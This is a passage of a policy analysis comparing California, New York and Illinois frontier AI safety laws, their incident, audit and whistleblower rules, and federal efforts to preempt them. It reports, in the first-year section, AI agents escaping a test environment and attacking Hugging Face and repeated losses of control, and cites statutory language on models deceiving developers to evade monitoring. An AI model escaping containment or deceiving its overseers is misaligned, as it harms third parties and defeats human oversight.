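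### Whether state laws delay a federal one

The three laws could also weaken demand for a federal one. If they make the problem look solved, voters lose interest, members of Congress can point to what California has done, and developers who already comply have less reason to ask for more. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related worry when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, warning that it could give the public "a false sense of security" about the technology. But he was objecting that the bill ignored small, specialised models, not that it would reduce demand for a federal law.

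The timing weakens the simple version of this argument. Young and colleagues count more than 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between January 2023 and January 2025, none of which passed, and no state had a frontier AI law in those two years. The most serious federal proposals came after California and New York had legislated, and their sponsors cite the states as a reason to act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork". CSIS thinks that state laws could speed up a national one. They may not have done so here, because Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Washington in the same months and might have been enough by itself to prompt the proposals.

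A more plausible version of the argument is that state laws may lower the ambition of a federal law without changing its chance of passing. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempting the states. CSIS describes the duties those laws share as a minimum common denominator. If Congress made that minimum the most any state could require, the states would have helped to set a low national standard.

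### What each side should expect to see

If the advocates of light rules are right, state frontier laws will drift apart as more legislatures pass them. Developers will release models late in the strict states or not at all, and compliance will take enough money and staff to show in their accounts. This forecast will be wrong if new states keep copying the existing laws and developers keep running a single compliance programme. The advocates also claim that one state can govern the country. That claim depends only on the California effect, so evidence for the effect supports them as much as it supports the states.

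Those who want stronger rules should expect the state laws to survive but have little effect. Nobody receiving the reports would have the expertise to act on them, and Washington would make the decisions in a real emergency. It would be good evidence against this view if a state attorney general caught a serious failure before federal officials did and forced a change. On delay, the test is whether a federal law requires more than Illinois does, or adopts the states' text and forbids them to go further.

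## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require and how far they reach

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in the amended form that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The three texts share whole paragraphs. Each requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, and none sets a standard that a model has to meet. While SB 53 was still a bill, committee staff at the California State Assembly wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they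 manage catastrophic risk.

### What all three laws require

The statutes define *catastrophic risk* in the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. The second exclusion probably puts most military use of a model beyond the states' reach.

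A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework on ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. It must comply with the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. For each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments and their results. Every three months, unless it arranges another schedule, it must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use.

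The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as they describe what they removed and why.

Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties. They must publish a short transparency report, report serious incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that hid a fatal incident would break the law in all three states but owe no fine under those clauses, although a state might still sue it under general consumer law.

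| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish, follow, review yearly | Same, described "in detail" | Same, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | With each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
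| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel, right to sue | No section in the Act | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the state's costs | Every year, with a share of the state's costs |
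| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who can seek fines | Attorney general | Attorney general; the office for registration | Attorney general; the agency for registration |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
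| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

### Where they differ

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the California and New York frameworks identical, which is very nearly right. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording might help a prosecutor there challenge a developer's vague framework.

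The enrolled text of Illinois's SB 315 gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as New York's law does, although Illinois is sometimes grouped with California, which allows 15 days. The period also starts earlier in Illinois and New York, when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, while California counts from the discovery of the incident.

California's act has the strongest whistleblower section of the three, and New York's has none. In California, an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. In both California and Illinois, the new protection covers only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who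 notice a danger have to rely on older, general whistleblower law.

New York and Illinois also require something close to registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly within either state unless it has filed a statement naming its main owners and paid its share of the cost of running the law. This falls well short of licensing because neither act has a procedure for refusing a filing, and the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day. The fee may matter more than the filing, since it pays for staff that California has to fund from its general budget, and Phillips-Robins and Singer doubted that the states could staff these laws properly. New York's office can also add reporting duties by regulation, for instance on what developers must disclose after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

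The laws also differ in how far they would defer to federal rules. California and New York may accept a federal standard in place of their own incident reporting. Illinois would accept one in place of its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires comparable outside audits, which no voluntary framework would do.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement.

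Illinois does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, much as listed companies do with their accountants. Hadfield and Clark's plan for private regulators included government oversight of those regulators, which Illinois left out. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer could audit that developer.

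Auditors get access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require them to work on its premises and bar them from copying documents or taking notes.

The audit covers compliance with only one section of the act, the section on frameworks and transparency. An auditor checks whether the framework covers the ten topics, whether the developer followed it, whether the developer issued its transparency reports and quarterly summaries, and whether its statements about them were true. The auditor does not judge whether the framework is any good. For example, if a framework promised to test for help with biological weapons by asking the model twenty questions, the developer would pass by asking them and reporting the answers.

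The duty to report incidents and the whistleblower rules are in a different section, so an auditor who found an unreported incident would have to mention it only if the developer had also broken its own framework, for example by skipping the framework's response procedure. This gap is odd, because an outside auditor could be most useful in catching a company that hides incidents.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the strength of the company's internal controls. It must also cover the audit method, the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but under the text they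 get it "with redactions", so the attorney general would probably need a subpoena to read the rest.

A published deviation would help a prosecutor, since a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law. That liability also gives developers a reason to promise less. The main protection against weaker promises is that developers must publish and justify material changes, so outsiders can see a framework getting weaker. The act requires a developer to retain an auditor each year but sets no deadline for the report, so some of the first reports may not come out until 2029.

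### A $600 million developer loses its weights

Suppose a developer has $600 million in revenue in 2027, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in early 2028, and learns in autumn 2028 that someone has stolen the model's weights. It counts as a large frontier developer under all three states' laws.

Before training starts, a developer has to file its ownership statement and pay its share in New York and Illinois if it does some of the work or will sell the model there. It must also publish a framework, and a single one could satisfy all three laws. When it releases the model, one transparency report could also satisfy all three if the summaries are machine-readable. The developer sends quarterly summaries to three different offices and undergoes an audit during the year.

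Then comes the theft. All three laws define a *critical safety incident* in the same way, as any of four events:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

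None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the state about a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anybody, even while a criminal group or a foreign government holds a working copy of the model. The 24-hour rule doesn't clearly cover such a theft either, because it applies when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death, and the theft is not yet a critical safety incident. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed was broader. That text, from the New York State Senate, counted theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

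The duty to report begins if someone later uses the stolen model and a person dies. New York and Illinois would expect a report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe the death resulted from the theft, and California within 15 days of discovery. A sensible company would send all three states the same short statement within 72 hours. But tracing a death to one stolen model could take months and might never succeed.

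The theft could still cost the developer money if it had not followed its own framework. For example, if the framework promised that two people would approve every export of weights and the company had let that practice lapse, each attorney general could sue. The company could also face a claim for misleading the public if it kept describing its security as sound. If it rewrote the security part of its framework in response to the theft, it would have to publish the new version with a justification, and the public might first learn of the theft that way.

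A $1 million fine is 0.17 percent of $600 million in annual revenue, or about 15 hours' worth. A $3 million fine, the most that New York or Illinois can impose for a repeat violation, is 0.5 percent, or just under two days' worth. The company would owe the same amount if all three states fined it the maximum for a first violation. None of the laws specifies how to count violations, though, so a court might treat a year of ignored approvals as one violation or as hundreds. How the court counts them could matter more to a developer than the cap.

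### California's first year

Only California's SB 53 was in force in 2026, so nearly all the evidence on whether these laws work comes from that state. The California legislature acknowledged in the statute that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 added a legal duty to follow them.

Most of the outside checking has come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In February it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. The model had crossed the framework's "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that this required extra protection against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI also pointed to a clarification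 in the model's safety report. A breach is hard to prove when the developer writes the rule, interprets it and clarifies it on the day of release.

The September accusation was more precise and concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May. The framework commits the company to assess each new model on cyber offence, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on harmful manipulation and on loss of control, and to give it a risk tier from one to three in each category. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, but had published no tiers for any of them. The Midas Project counted at least three violations during the year.

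OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. That answer might be enough for cyber offence, which both documents cover, but it is much weaker on loss of control, for which the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment. SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarise the assessments a developer makes under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, the report should have included the results, and if it didn't, it seems not to have followed its framework.

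The law probably led OpenAI to make a written promise about loss of control, but according to the Midas Project, the company did not publish the assessment it had promised.

In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The fullest account is the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which no court has yet tested. It alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out days later, when Hugging Face told it.

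None of this triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. The attack did not meet the law's thresholds for harm, since nobody was hurt or killed and the damage to one platform was far below $1 billion. The clause on deceptive models came closest, but it covers only models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's original bill covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if that showed an increased risk of critical harm, so the attack might well have qualified. California officials learned of the biggest known loss of control so far because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

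In August OpenAI asked California to go further than SB 53, which the company had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a tougher law might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. According to The Next Web, the company was also rewriting its own safety rules because of the attack. SB 53 had little to do with this rewrite, which is the clearest change in safety practice at any developer in 2026.

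### The lawsuit that leaves out SB 53

California Attorney General Rob Bonta responded by opening a formal investigation, and his office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, as Barmann reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026).

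The caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The remedies may be part of the reason. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under the older laws, Bonta can also ask a judge for an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models and, if granted, would have more effect than any fine under the frontier laws.

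During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, which the reporting duty had not revealed. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of the full set of incidents, and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

States without a frontier law have used similar tools. Pennsylvania joined a coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI and asserted that the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate its own probe of OpenAI and other developers.

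On this evidence, states can investigate and sue a frontier developer in 2026 without a frontier AI law. The strongest argument for SB 53 is that it creates a public record to hold a company to. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading and that the company broke its own internal policies. Such claims are easier to prove when the law requires a company to write its policies down, though he could have made much the same claim about voluntary promises.

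The public doesn't know whether any developer has filed an incident report under SB 53, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. New York and Illinois will do the same. Developers may have filed none, given how the law defines an incident, even in a year when one company lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

### How far the laws reach

OpenAI's single Frontier Governance Framework fits the California effect, but one of its four risk categories, harmful manipulation, suggests European influence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes that risk, while none of the three state laws mentions it. The laws have produced a national document, but it is less clear that they have led to a national practice. OpenAI describes the framework as an explanation of how its existing practices "align with specific regulatory requirements", and it went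 on rating its models under the older framework.

The laws apply even to developers based in other states, and the exceptions are few. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and that exception could cover more as the government buys more AI. New York exempts academic research at its universities and Empire AI, a computing consortium in the state, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

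The Illinois lawmakers' claim that three states with a fifth of the population make up about 40 percent of the US AI market deserves some suspicion. If both figures are right, AI spending per resident is more than two and a half times as high in the three states as elsewhere. The three states produce about a quarter of US economic output, so a share somewhat above a fifth is plausible, and heavy spending by technology and financial firms could push it higher. But 40 percent looks more like a figure that also counts where AI companies are based. Whether a developer could afford to stop selling in a state depends on its customers there, wherever its head office is.

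The exact share hardly matters while the laws require little more than documents and an audit. If a state imposed a heavier requirement, such as a delay before release or a minimum safety standard, the difference between 20 and 40 percent could determine whether developers complied or left.

### What would settle it

Some of the missing evidence should be available soon. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly, anonymised figures on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. An incident count of zero would be better evidence that the law's definitions are narrow than that the models are safe. Several whistleblower reports would be better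 evidence that the law was having an effect inside the companies.

A fine under SB 53 would be better evidence that the law binds developers than an injunction in the nuisance case. The injunction would show that California can change how a company tests its models, but only by using much older laws. OpenAI's missing risk tiers look like the obvious test of SB 53, because the company made a specific promise to publish them and anyone can check whether it did. If California never brings that case, developers will reasonably conclude that their frameworks have little binding force.

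The Illinois audits will be harder to interpret. A clean report could mean that a developer kept its commitments or that it weakened them to make them easier to meet. Someone will have to compare each year's framework with the previous one to tell which.

A developer could also withhold a model from California, New York or Illinois and blame the law. That would be strong evidence that the rules require more than paperwork, and it would weaken the claim that a large state can set terms for everyone. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra while SB 53 was in force.

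## Whether state laws can survive lawsuits and funding threats

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, gave federal officials several ways to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The Justice Department was to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered "onerous" and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were to look for grounds to override state law. But state AI laws stay enforceable until a court or Congress acts, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). A year later, the order has had little effect on state laws covering frontier AI.

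### What has become of the order

The attorney general set up an AI Litigation Task Force one day before the 30-day deadline. The Department of Justice memo that created it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), limits its work to challenging state laws that conflict with the president's policy of "minimally burdensome" national rules. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

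Since then the department has taken part in two known cases, both started by Elon Musk's company xAI. In April it joined xAI's suit against Colorado. In August it filed a statement of interest in the company's suit against Minnesota, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a filing gives the judge the government's view without making the government a party. It is not clear that the task force was behind either step. The department's announcement on Colorado did not mention it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's alert *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In mid-June the Associated Press wrote, in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state's AI law or withholding money. That is right only if joining xAI's suit against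 Colorado doesn't count as going to court.

Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the Justice Department formed another group in November to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. It is unclear whether the January task force continues alongside it.

Sources conflict on whether the Commerce Department has published its list of state AI laws, which was due on 11 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* reports that the list came out that day and included Colorado's law and California's SB 53. But Jenner & Block wrote after 24 April that the department had yet to release it. A law firm telling clients which laws are at risk is a much more reliable source than a wiki. The broadband agency also postponed its guidance on which states would lose money five days before the deadline, which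 fits the firm's account. So Commerce missed the deadline by at least six weeks. It probably still hasn't published the list, because the measures that depend on it haven't appeared either.

If a list does appear, SB 53 could well be on it. The order requires Commerce to look for laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, as the law firm Baker Botts explained in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. The frontier laws don't regulate outputs, but they mostly require disclosures.

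The broadband threat concerns BEAD, the $42.45 billion programme that Congress created in 2021. About $21 billion remains after the first round of state plans, and states want to spend some of it on things other than building networks, such as digital literacy or cheap devices. Under the order, a state on the Commerce list cannot have these "non-deployment" funds. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of Commerce that runs BEAD, has kept putting off the rules:

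- On 6 March it delayed guidance on how states could spend the money and which states were ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).
- In June its head told a House subcommittee that guidance would come "this summer".
- On 3 September it opened a new round for homes that still lack service and left other uses to later guidance. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) mentions no condition about AI laws.
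- The next day it said that more guidance was not coming right away, as reported by Neenan (2026), in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*.
- On 30 September states were still waiting, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

The same order directs other agencies to consider awarding discretionary grants on the condition that states do not enforce their AI laws while receiving the money. This could eventually matter more than BEAD because it covers far more programmes.

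The FCC's task, the one closest to frontier safety, was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. But its 90 days start when the Commerce list is published, so it has no deadline until then. The FTC acted four months late, in July 2026, when it proposed a statement on how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI. The proposal singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

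### Whether an AI law can cost a state its broadband money

The Supreme Court's main test for grant conditions comes from *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told states to raise the drinking age to 21 or lose 5 percent of certain highway funds, and the Court upheld the condition. It held that a condition must serve the general welfare, be unambiguous, relate to the purpose of the federal programme, and not require anything unconstitutional. It added that a large enough threat could amount to coercion. In 2012 the Court found coercion when Congress threatened to withhold all Medicaid money, more than 10 percent of an average state's budget, from states that refused to expand the programme.

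The states' weakest objection to the BEAD condition is that it is coercive. California was originally allocated about $1.86 billion and is taking $1.4 billion for its first plan, which leaves less than half a billion dollars at stake. That is a one-time sum for a state whose general fund exceeds $200 billion a year.

Relatedness is a much better objection. A drinking age relates to highway funding because drunk teenagers crash cars on highways, but it is hard to see how a developer's safety framework relates to cables in rural California. The order's drafters seem to have noticed this problem, because the order requires NTIA's notice to explain how a fragmented set of state AI laws threatens BEAD networks and the growth of AI applications that need them, according to ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*. An expert quoted on longform.social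 thought the wording of that link would be the most interesting legal question. The argument may have some force against rules on everyday AI products, but it has very little against laws that bind a handful of developers, because a developer's transparency report doesn't affect whether people buy broadband.

States can also object that Congress never set this condition, whereas it did set the one in *Dole*. The BEAD statute lists what states may fund, including networks, mapping, Wi-Fi in apartment buildings and programmes to get people online, and lets the head of NTIA approve other uses that serve the programme's goals. It does not mention AI laws, and an agency can't impose conditions that its statute doesn't authorise. The order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so the condition may not apply at all.

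Courts have ruled against conditions much like this one. In September 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the Department of Homeland Security from requiring states to help with immigration enforcement to get emergency grants. In November 2025 the chief judge of the same court ruled against a similar condition on transport money. Both judges thought the condition had too little to do with the grants' purposes. Trial court rulings don't bind other courts, but a state with a frontier law would cite them prominently if it sued.

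California has shown how a state might respond without waiting for a court ruling. The current BEAD terms bar states that take the money from enforcing net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat all websites alike, or rules that affect broadband prices. On 3 November 2026, California accepted its $1.4 billion, to connect about 270,000 people, while contesting those terms (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). NTIA did not give way (Neenan 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). If the terms included an AI condition, a state could likewise take the money, keep its law and leave Washington to sue or claw the money back. This is risky because the government could argue that the state agreed to the condition by signing. Advocacy groups had urged California to refuse the money for that reason.

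### What the courts have and have not decided

The three main cases so far all come from xAI.

| Case | State law | What has happened | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *xAI v. Bonta*, California, filed December 2025 | AB 2013: developers must publish high-level summaries of their training data | Judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law; xAI appealed | Whether the law is constitutional |
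| *xAI v. Weiser*, Colorado, filed April 2026 | SB24-205: duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination | State agreed in April not to enforce the law for the time being | Any of xAI's four claims |
| *xAI v. Ellison*, Minnesota, filed July 2026 | HF 1606: ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people | Judge refused an emergency order in July and an injunction in September; xAI appealed | Whether the ban violates free speech |

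In its lawsuit, xAI argued that Colorado's AI law compelled and burdened speech, reached beyond the state's borders, was too vague and treated people unequally. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* sets out the free-speech argument, which was that the law forced changes to expressive content. If it did, the state would have to pass *strict scrutiny*, a test few laws survive, by showing that it had a compelling reason and used the least restrictive means available.

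The Justice Department instead objected, among other things, to the law's exemption for AI systems meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. It did not raise interstate commerce, the first argument in the task force's own memo. One possible reason is that federal civil rights law lets the attorney general join a private suit alleging unequal treatment on grounds such as race or sex. The frontier laws don't sort people into groups, so the department couldn't use that power to join a suit against them. Three days after the intervention, Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026) recorded that Colorado's attorney general had agreed, before any ruling, to hold off enforcing the law while lawmakers considered a replacement, which they later passed.

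Minnesota's "nudification" ban has so far survived xAI's attempts to block it in court. Only one legislator voted against the ban, which took effect on 1 August and carries penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused it because the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested that the harm was not urgent. On 4 September he also refused a longer injunction, mainly because of the same delay, and xAI appealed that day, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that Frank also found no irreparable harm and thought the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state, but left the First Amendment question for later.

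The ruling is useful to states but not very solid. The Supreme Court has long treated even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm, so it is awkward to find no such harm without asking whether the law restricts protected speech. The appeals court could send the case back for that reason alone. The Justice Department backed xAI even though the White House had said it would not target state laws protecting children, and even though a study that Frank cited had estimated that one AI tool produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days.

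The California case is the closest to the frontier laws, because AB 2013 also makes AI developers publish information about their models. Simpson treats it as a test of AI transparency law in *xAI v. Bonta*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP. On about 4 or 5 March 2026, the trial court refused to suspend the law, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). In late April, xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, as Jenner & Block noted. The trial court's refusal means only that xAI hadn't shown enough, at an early stage, to have the law stopped while the case goes on, not that the law was upheld.

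### The interstate commerce argument after the pork case

Under the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state laws that burden interstate trade, courts almost always strike down a law that favours local firms over outsiders. That argument has no real chance against SB 53, because most of the companies it burdens are Californian. New York's and Illinois's laws mostly burden companies from other states, but they apply the same terms to local ones.

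*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes it hard to win a lawsuit based on the White House's complaint that states regulate beyond their borders. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians eat a lot of pork and produce almost none, so nearly all the cost of changing the pens fell on farmers in other states. The producers argued that a state may not in practice control farming elsewhere, and all nine justices rejected that as a general rule. Two members of Congress complained in a March 2026 letter that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global. That may be a good political objection, but after *Ross* it isn't enough for a court to strike down a law.

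Under an older test, a court can still strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The pork producers lost by five votes to four, but five justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against them only because she saw no way to weigh their costs against Californians' moral objections to the pens. A developer with good evidence of high costs could therefore try the same argument.

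A challenger would struggle to find that evidence under the present laws. Compliance probably costs even the smallest covered company around 1 percent of revenue or less, and the benefit weighed against that cost is a lower chance of mass death. A law that delayed releases for months would be far more vulnerable to a lawsuit. An attempt by one state to regulate a model that a company trains and uses only inside another state would be too, because *Ross* did not clearly protect laws that directly control transactions with no connection to the state that passed them.

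### The First Amendment and compulsory safety documents

Free speech challenges are the more serious threat, because the frontier laws work mainly by making companies write and publish documents. Courts let governments require businesses to disclose many things, such as ingredients and interest rates. The leading case, *Zauderer* (1985), concerned an Ohio rule that lawyers who advertised no-win-no-fee services must tell clients that those who lost might still owe costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted aims other than preventing deception, and the one that covers New York upheld a rule requiring calorie counts on menus in 2009.

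*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows a limit to this tolerance. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and policed hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not ordinary commercial speech because they proposed no sale and made companies take a position on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law would probably fail.

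A safety framework falls between a calorie count and those reports. It covers a product's physical dangers rather than what people may say online, and the developer chooses its own tests and wording. But much of a framework is prediction and judgement rather than fact. The state also defines the "catastrophic risk" that the developer has to write about, and people disagree about how real that risk is. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit upheld a block on a California requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful material, partly because the requirement forced them to give opinions. Incident reports are much safer from legal challenge than frameworks, because they state what happened and go to officials in confidence.

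The states probably have the stronger argument, but not by much. If a court did apply strict scrutiny, California would have to explain why confidential reports wouldn't be enough, when SB 53 already accepts confidential summaries for models that a company uses internally. If the state lost on publication, the incident reports and whistleblower protections would remain, but companies would no longer have to publish the promises that outsiders such as the Midas Project check.

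The administration has a reason to be careful about First Amendment challenges to state disclosure laws, because the amendment binds Congress and the FCC as much as California. A ruling that no government may make AI developers publish safety information would also rule out the federal disclosure standard that the same executive order asks the FCC to consider.

### Preemption without a federal statute

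Congress has passed no law on frontier safety for a state law to collide with, and the June 2026 order on testing is voluntary.

The FTC's theory is that a state law requiring a company to change a model's truthful answers forces the company to deceive its customers, which violates the federal ban on deceptive practices. This theory has problems even when applied to discrimination laws. A company can change an answer and tell users that it did. The FTC Act also has no clause displacing state law, and the Supreme Court refused in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) to defer to a drug regulator that had merely declared state lawsuits preempted. A policy statement carries even less weight than a formal rule. The theory doesn't apply to the frontier laws, because they don't tell developers what a model should answer. They forbid misleading statements about risk, which is roughly what the FTC Act does too.

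The FCC would first need legal authority to preempt state AI rules. After it repealed its own net neutrality rules, it tried to stop states from writing theirs, and the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the ban in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). The court held that an agency without the power to regulate a subject also has no power to preempt state rules on it. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, and that authority is hard to extend to how a company tests whether its model will help someone make nerve agents.

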